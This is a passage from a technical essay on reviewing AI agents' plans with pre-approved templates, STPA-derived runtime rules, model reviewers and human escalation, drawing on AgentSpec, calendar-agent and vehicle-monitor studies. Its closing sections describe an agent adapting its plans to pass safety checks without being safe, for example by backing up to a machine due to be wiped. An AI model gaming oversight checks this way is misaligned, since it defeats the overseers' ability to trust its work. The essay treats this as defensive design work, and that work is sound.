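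The figure of 2.6 that critics of approval boards often cite is weak evidence about safety, because DORA's measure of performance includes how often a team releases software and how long a change takes to go live. A board that meets every two weeks makes both worse almost by definition.

The finding on failed changes is more relevant, but the survey could detect only large effects. Respondents chose from broad bands, and the lowest was "0%-15%". An organisation whose board cut failures from 10% to 2% would have given the same answer before and after. The survey also collected data at only one point in time, so it can't separate cause from effect. DORA notes that organisations often add approvals after things have gone wrong, which would make boards look bad even if they helped. The survey recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so they came mostly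 from organisations that already knew the methods DORA recommends.

DORA also keeps review. It recommends that a colleague on the same team check each change, with automated tests to catch errors early. Its result is stronger evidence against distant reviewers than against per-change review. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* sensibly points out that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications.

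Firms' own records are better evidence than a survey. The FCA's *Implementing technology change* analyses more than a million changes that British financial firms made in 2019. Boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none that year. Of the major changes, 3.8% led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

This doesn't prove the boards were useless. Major changes are riskier to begin with, and a board can improve a proposal without rejecting it, or discourage people from submitting a bad one. Emergency changes skip or shorten some of the usual checks, yet only 1.5% of them caused a new incident. The true figure may be higher, since an emergency change often repairs something that is already broken, and staff may not record further trouble as a new incident. The records don't clearly support DORA's approach either. Firms with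 smaller, more frequent releases had fewer problems, but those that did more of their development in the DevOps style had slightly more failed changes, in a sample too small to be conclusive.

Forrester's *The New Change Management* also reports survey evidence of a strong correlation between effective change management and system availability. But Forrester found that many organisations send every change to a board regardless of risk. DORA considers this a mistake because it leaves reviewers too little time for the dangerous changes.

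If pre-approved templates covered 90% of the plans from the server company's agent, people would have to review only 500 a day. At ten minutes each, the reviews would cost about $8,300 a day instead of $83,000. Or the company could keep all 35 reviewers and give them an hour and forty minutes for each plan.

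## Turning a design-time analysis into run-time checks

A pre-approved template saves review time only if a program can check whether the team's analysis applies to each new plan. The team analyses the hazards once and writes down what must hold, as conditions that a program can test quickly for every plan. ReSonAte derives its failure probabilities, and ModelPlex its checks on controllers, in the same way.

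For the server agent, one such chain might look like this:

| Stage | Entry |
|---|---|
| Loss | The company loses its orders |
| Hazard | No sound copy of the orders database exists |
| Unsafe control action | The agent deletes the database when there is no other sound copy |
| Constraint | The agent may delete a database only if a sound copy exists on another machine |
| Check | Before a deletion, a program looks up where the backup is, how old it is and whether its contents match |

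The last line is weaker than the one above it because a program can't test whether a copy is "sound" in every sense. The program tests the copy's location, age and contents, and the team has to judge whether that is close enough.

Recording the whole chain lets the team see which checks it has to revisit if the server company replaces its backup system. Tetteh and colleagues derived 29 principles for their hazard analysis tool from chains like this one, and tied each principle to the place in the code that enforces it.

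### From STPA to rules for a calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) goes through the derivation for an agent that resolves calendar clashes using three tools, which list events, change an event and send an email. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in its email to colleagues, even though nobody has attacked it and each tool works as intended.

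Their version of STPA goes as follows:

1. List the people affected, here the user and everyone else invited to the events.
2. Write down what each of them values, and turn it into a loss. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. The others value timely news, so a late notice is a loss.
3. Find behaviour that could cause each loss, such as putting private information in an email.
4. Decide which losses matter enough, and write requirements. Emails must contain only essential details unless the user authorises more, and the agent must promptly tell everyone invited about a change.
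5. Turn the requirements into specifications a program can test. The details of an event are private to people who aren't attending it, and no email may contain data private to its recipient. After changing an event, the agent must immediately email each attendee once.

A program can test whether data labeled "private" is about to go to someone not on the attendee list, but it can't judge whether a detail is "essential".

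A program enforces the specifications in four tiers. It blocks some data flows or sequences of tool calls, requires others, allows others without asking, and has the user confirm the doubtful ones. For example, it could allow one email to each attendee after a change, but ask the user before including anything private.

These tiers can conflict. Doshi and colleagues mention a cautious policy that blocks all emails once the agent has listed the events, much like Schneider's rule against sending after reading. The agent almost certainly has to list the events to find a clash, and it must send emails after changing an event, so under this policy it could not do its job without breaking a rule.

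The limit that Schneider proved for monitors also applies to required actions. If the agent stops before sending the emails, a monitor can't make it send them by refusing its other actions.

Doshi and colleagues demonstrated their approach only in a formal model. They described the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a logic-based language, and used its analyser to search all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, the analyser quickly found a sequence that put private data in an outgoing email. It found no violation once the rules were added, and the agent could still create an event, move it and tell the participants.

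This demonstration used no real calendar, and no language model chose the actions. The program that would intercept an agent's tool calls and the tests on real workflows are still proposals. The tests would also measure how often users have to confirm something.

The labels are also a proposal. Agents commonly connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, which offers only optional hints about what a tool does. Doshi and colleagues would require labels for a tool's capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far to trust its output. The guarantee depends on these labels. If the appointment is labelled "public", the email passes every rule.

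They also restrict the approach to agents with narrow tasks, because precise requirements are hard to write for an agent that can do anything. Most of the server agent's 40 actions are narrow enough, though "run a script" probably isn't.

### What AgentSpec measured

Simpler programs that intercept actions already exist. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing rules, each with a trigger, a check and a response. In one example, a money transfer triggers a check of whether the recipient is outside the family, and if so, the program asks the user. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a fixed action or have the language model reconsider.

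Loading a rule took 1.42 milliseconds on average. Checking the conditions took 2.83 milliseconds for an agent that writes code, which ran for 25.4 seconds on average, and 1.11 milliseconds for a household robot, which ran for 9.82 seconds on average. At the slower rate, checking each step of a ten-step plan once would take about 28 milliseconds.

With the rules, the robot completed no hazardous tasks in any of the ten categories, compared with up to 79% of those in a category without them. Its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which stops the robot from pouring liquid on anything not listed as safe to wet, prevented 96 hazardous cases.

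The code agent received 750 risky instructions and tried to run a program in response to 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, and the researchers judged 58 of the flagged ones harmless after reading them. In two of the 25 categories, the rules flagged nothing because the agent had not written the faulty code it was asked for. Excluding those two categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%.

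The researchers wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks in the test. The results are therefore good evidence that rules can stop hazards already described, while adding very little time, but they provide little evidence about other hazards.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model, OpenAI's o1, write the rules, giving it a tenth of the code and robot cases as examples. Its rules caught 87% of the remaining risky code. Some were too narrow, such as a rule that protected only the configuration files named in the examples. Others were too broad, such as a rule that banned all pouring and so stopped the robot from watering a plant.

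The robot results are harder to interpret because the paper says o1's rules caught 95.56% of the risky cases but gives their recall, which normally means the same thing, as 70.96%. For self-driving cars, where o1 had no example cases, its rules prevented illegal driving in five of eight scenarios. Newer models may well write better rules, but a team would still have to check for both kinds of error.

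### Three monitors for one hazard

One constraint may need several checks, because it can fail for several reasons. *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection* (Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues, 2022) shows this for an automatic emergency brake. The monitors in the paper check execution, but a team could derive checks on plans in the same way.

When the brake controller slows the car, it sends a status of 1, 2 or 3 to the speed controller, which should then release the throttle. If the car brakes and accelerates at once, it may get too close to the vehicle ahead. The analysis found three possible causes, and the researchers wrote a check for each:

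| Cause | Check |
|---|---|
| The speed controller ignores the status | If the status is 1, 2 or 3, the throttle must be off |
| The status arrives late | The time between two messages must stay below a limit |
| The brake controller doesn't update the status | If deceleration exceeds a limit, the status must not be zero |

In a simulation, the researchers made the brake controller send the wrong status. The gap to the vehicle ahead shrank to 1.9 metres, below the safe minimum of 2.4. The check on the brake controller detected the fault well before that. The other two checks detected nothing, because the messages arrived on time and the speed controller responded correctly to the status it received.

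They also simulated an attacker who delayed messages from the sensors. The network monitor detected the delay first and a check on the brake controller detected it later, so an extra level of checks can also catch what another level misses.

The backup constraint can also fail in several ways. The agent may skip the backup, the backup program may report success after writing an empty file, or the inventory may list the disk under the wrong server. A check that only reads the backup program's report would detect a skipped backup but not the other two failures.

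### Safety certificates with conditions

A team may want to vary how much it permits according to the situation, not just allow or forbid an action. Schneider and Trapp (2013), in *Conditional safety certification of open adaptive systems*, show how a system can do this by evaluating a safety certificate while it runs. (This is the Schneider at Fraunhofer again.)

A baler, for example, can take over the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it, and the two may come from different manufacturers. Schneider, Trapp and colleagues (2021) explain in *WAP* that there are too many combinations to analyse in advance, so existing products work only for fixed pairs that the manufacturers have studied. With conditional certificates, experts check each machine separately and certify what it guarantees if the other machines meet certain demands and certain facts about the surroundings hold. When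 the farmer connects the machines, software checks whether each condition is true and grants the best guarantee the results support.

The conditions can include location. A tractor that starts moving by itself is more dangerous near houses, where bystanders are more common, than in a remote field. The baler could therefore use GPS and a map to allow full automation only in certain areas. A default guarantee, which needs no conditions, permits very limited operation, for example without automatic steering.

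Reich, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities*, derive certificates for two trucks that drive close together to save fuel. A human drives the leading truck, and software controls the distance of the one behind:

| Conditions | Result |
|---|---|
| Radio delay under 300 milliseconds, follower's speed measurement working, leader's speed accurate to 2 km/h | Small gap |
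| The same, but leader's speed accurate only to 4 km/h | Larger gap |
| Anything less | No automated following |

The leading truck can guarantee that its measured speed is accurate to within 2 km/h only while two different methods of measuring it both work. If its wheel sensors fail, it can guarantee accuracy only to within 4 km/h. At 80 km/h, if the leader can brake at 9.81 m/s², the larger error adds about 1.2 metres to the safe gap. Without a certificate, engineers would have to assume the worst case all the time, and the wider gap would make the trucks use more fuel than necessary.

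Reich and colleagues add that a measurement that replaces a worst-case assumption has to be as dependable as the hazard demands. If the server company relies on a log of connections to permit deletions, that log becomes part of its safety system. A certificate for the migration template might use it like this:

| Conditions | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| Only the website has connected to server A in the past 35 days, and a sound backup exists on a third machine | All ten steps |
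| Only the website has connected to A in the past 35 days | Steps 1 to 8, leaving the database on A |
| Neither condition is certain | Steps 1 to 3, which only copy data |

A snapshot of connections on the 12th would miss the billing program, which runs at the end of the month, but a 35-day log would include it. The log would still miss a program that runs once a year, or one that finance installed last week. The default is to stop before moving the website, because otherwise the billing program would keep reading from A after new orders started going to B.

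### The combined procedure

The company can combine templates, rules and reviewers like this:

1. A program compares each plan with the approved templates. A plan matches only if it has the same steps in the same order, with parameters in the ranges the team analysed.
2. The program checks every plan, matched or not, against the rules, the limits and the record of other plans. It returns plans that break a rule to the agent. Matched plans that pass can go ahead, as far as their certificate allows.
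3. Unmatched plans that pass go to a model reviewer, along with fresh information from the servers.
4. Plans that the reviewer doubts go to a person, as do unmatched plans with a step that nobody can undo.
5. When anyone finds a new hazard, the team updates its analysis, derives a new rule and tests the rule on last month's plans.

Suppose the approved migration template requires a backup on a third machine. The agent's plan puts the backup on server A, so it doesn't match the template, and the backup rule returns the plan to the agent. The agent changes the location but also replaces the record count with another kind of comparison, so the plan still doesn't match. The model reviewer finds in the log that an unknown program read from A on 31 August. A person calls finance, learns about the billing program and refuses the plan. The team then adds the 35-day log to its rules for every deletion,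 not only for this template.

The matching in step 1 has to be strict. Some systems already reuse plans to save money. *AgenticCache* (2026) describes templates that a program finds by similarity or pattern. *Agentic Plan Caching* (2025) looks them up by keyword and, if none fits, has the agent solve the task and then builds a new template from the log. Both methods are too loose for safety, because "back up to server A" is very similar to "back up to server C", and a log is evidence only that a plan finished once. However, *AgenticCache* found that plans in robot tasks tend to follow one another in predictable patterns, which is some reason to hope that templates can cover a large share of an agent's work.

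According to claudefa.st, a third-party guide, Claude Code's automatic mode follows a similar order. It applies the user's rules first, then allows read-only actions and edits in the working folder, and sends everything else to a model. It also ignores broad rules that would let the agent run any code, for much the same reason the server team should keep "run a script" out of its templates.

People come last in the procedure because they tire of approving requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this fatigue as a reason for auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users now approve 97% of requests, up from 93%.

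### Working it on 5,000 plans

Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 daily plans match a template, and the other 1,000 go to the model reviewer, which passes 50 on to people. At 20 minutes each, those 50 reviews take people about 17 hours a day. At the earlier prices, this costs about $1,670, plus $50 for the model reviews, compared with $83,000 for ten-minute human reviews of every plan.

The figure of 50 depends on the reviewer's false alarm rate. At the rate Anthropic measured on real actions, about 40 of 1,000 safe ten-step plans would raise an alarm, but at StepGuard's rate on hand-labelled runs, 240 would, which means 80 hours of work. The 50 also have to include the plans with irreversible steps. If a tenth of the unmatched plans permanently delete something, those plans alone would take people 33 hours a day. The team should therefore write templates for common deletions early, even though they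 need the most careful analysis.

The next table varies the share of unmatched plans. It assumes that one person is on duty day and night, that 5% of unmatched plans reach that person, and that the simple queue formula from the cost comparison applies:

| Unmatched plans | Plans for people per day | Hours of work | Average time to a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25 | 8.3 | 31 minutes |
| 20% | 50 | 16.7 | 65 minutes |
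| 25% | 62.5 | 20.8 | 2.5 hours |
| 28% | 70 | 23.3 | 12 hours |
| 30% | 75 | 25.0 | No limit, because the queue keeps growing |

The procedure breaks down at 72 plans a day, when 28.8% of plans are unmatched, and it becomes very slow just before that. A second person on duty would double the limit.

It is harder to prepare for several things getting worse at once. If the company installs a new kind of database, the unmatched share might rise to 40%, and the model might have low confidence in 10% of those plans because they are unfamiliar. People would then get 200 plans a day, four times as many as before. If each plan also took 40 minutes instead of 20, the work would grow from 17 hours a day to 133.

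The reviewers might respond by spending two minutes on each plan, and the company's records would then show a short queue and no sign of trouble. It would be safer to cap the queue and restrict the agent to template plans whenever the queue reaches the limit.

New templates reduce the load over time. Each unmatched plan costs about $1.72, which covers the model review and an average of one minute of a person's time. A template that takes the team 4.8 hours to analyse therefore pays for itself after about 280 plans, compared with 9,600 if only the savings on model reviews are counted.

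### Gaps that the rules inherit

One objection is that rules have the same gaps as the analysis behind them. Proving that a check meets its requirement doesn't help with a hazard for which nobody wrote a requirement. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes a robot with a separate safety function that its developers formally verified and can trace back to its requirements. The paper acknowledges that a complete safety argument has to consider more than formal verification.

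The procedure can even make a gap worse. If the template omits the billing program, the mistake a reviewer might make once can occur 50 times a day without anyone reading the plans.

The company could send a random sample of matched plans to the model reviewer. If one flawed template produced two hazardous plans a day, a daily sample of 200 out of 4,000 would include one of them about once every ten days. The reviews would cost $10 a day, and at a 4% false alarm rate people would spend about 2.7 hours a day on the alarms. Reviewing all 4,000 would cost only $200 a day, but the alarms would take people 53 hours. Sampling gives the company a chance to find the flaw before it causes harm many times, though it can't protect against the first hazardous plan, and the reviewer may miss the hazard.

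### The right template in the wrong context

A plan can also match a template perfectly in a situation the team never considered. The Cruise robotaxi's pull-over was an example. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes approving each use together with its context, not the use alone. In its example, a delivery drone has to land on the spot if it loses its network connection, which is hazardous if a delivery robot is underneath. The designer therefore approves particular routes and locations. The designer may not control the robot or be able to predict its movements, so the drone has to cope with the robot moving at random.

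The conditional certificate for the migration does something similar, provided that a missing fact counts as a failed condition, as it should have for the robotaxi. Under that rule, though, if the connection log is unavailable for a morning, every migration stops after step 3, even if it is safe.

This answers the objection only for contexts that somebody has turned into a condition. A rule about connections can't detect a court order requiring the company to keep the database on A as evidence. A person might know about the order, which is a reason to keep people involved in unusual deletions even when every condition holds.

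### Passing the checks without being safe

The hardest objection is that the planner may adapt to the checks. If the agent revises each refused plan until one passes, or the company trains it on records of which plans passed, the process favours plans that satisfy the rules, whether or not they are safe. The agent might put the backup on another machine that is due to be wiped tonight, or compare the backup with itself. It could do this without intending to deceive, because these plans may be the easiest that pass.

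Doshi and colleagues note that attackers may be able to tailor their attacks to a particular defence, which is partly why they prefer fixed rules over using a model as the reviewer. A persuasive explanation can't change the result of a fixed rule, but a planner that finds a loophole in the rule can use it every time until somebody closes it.

The company can make loopholes harder to find by checking results instead of descriptions. Before step 9, for example, a program that the agent doesn't control could restore the backup on a spare server and compare it with the original. This takes far longer than a three-millisecond check, so it makes sense only for steps that nobody can undo. The company can also limit the number of revisions and show the human reviewer all the refused versions. If a plan failed the backup rule four times, the reviewer should then examine its backup more closely.

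The results of the random sample should also stay out of the agent's training, so that the agent can't adapt to them. If fewer plans break the rules each month but the share of hazardous plans in the sample stays the same, the agent is probably getting better at passing the checks without getting any safer.
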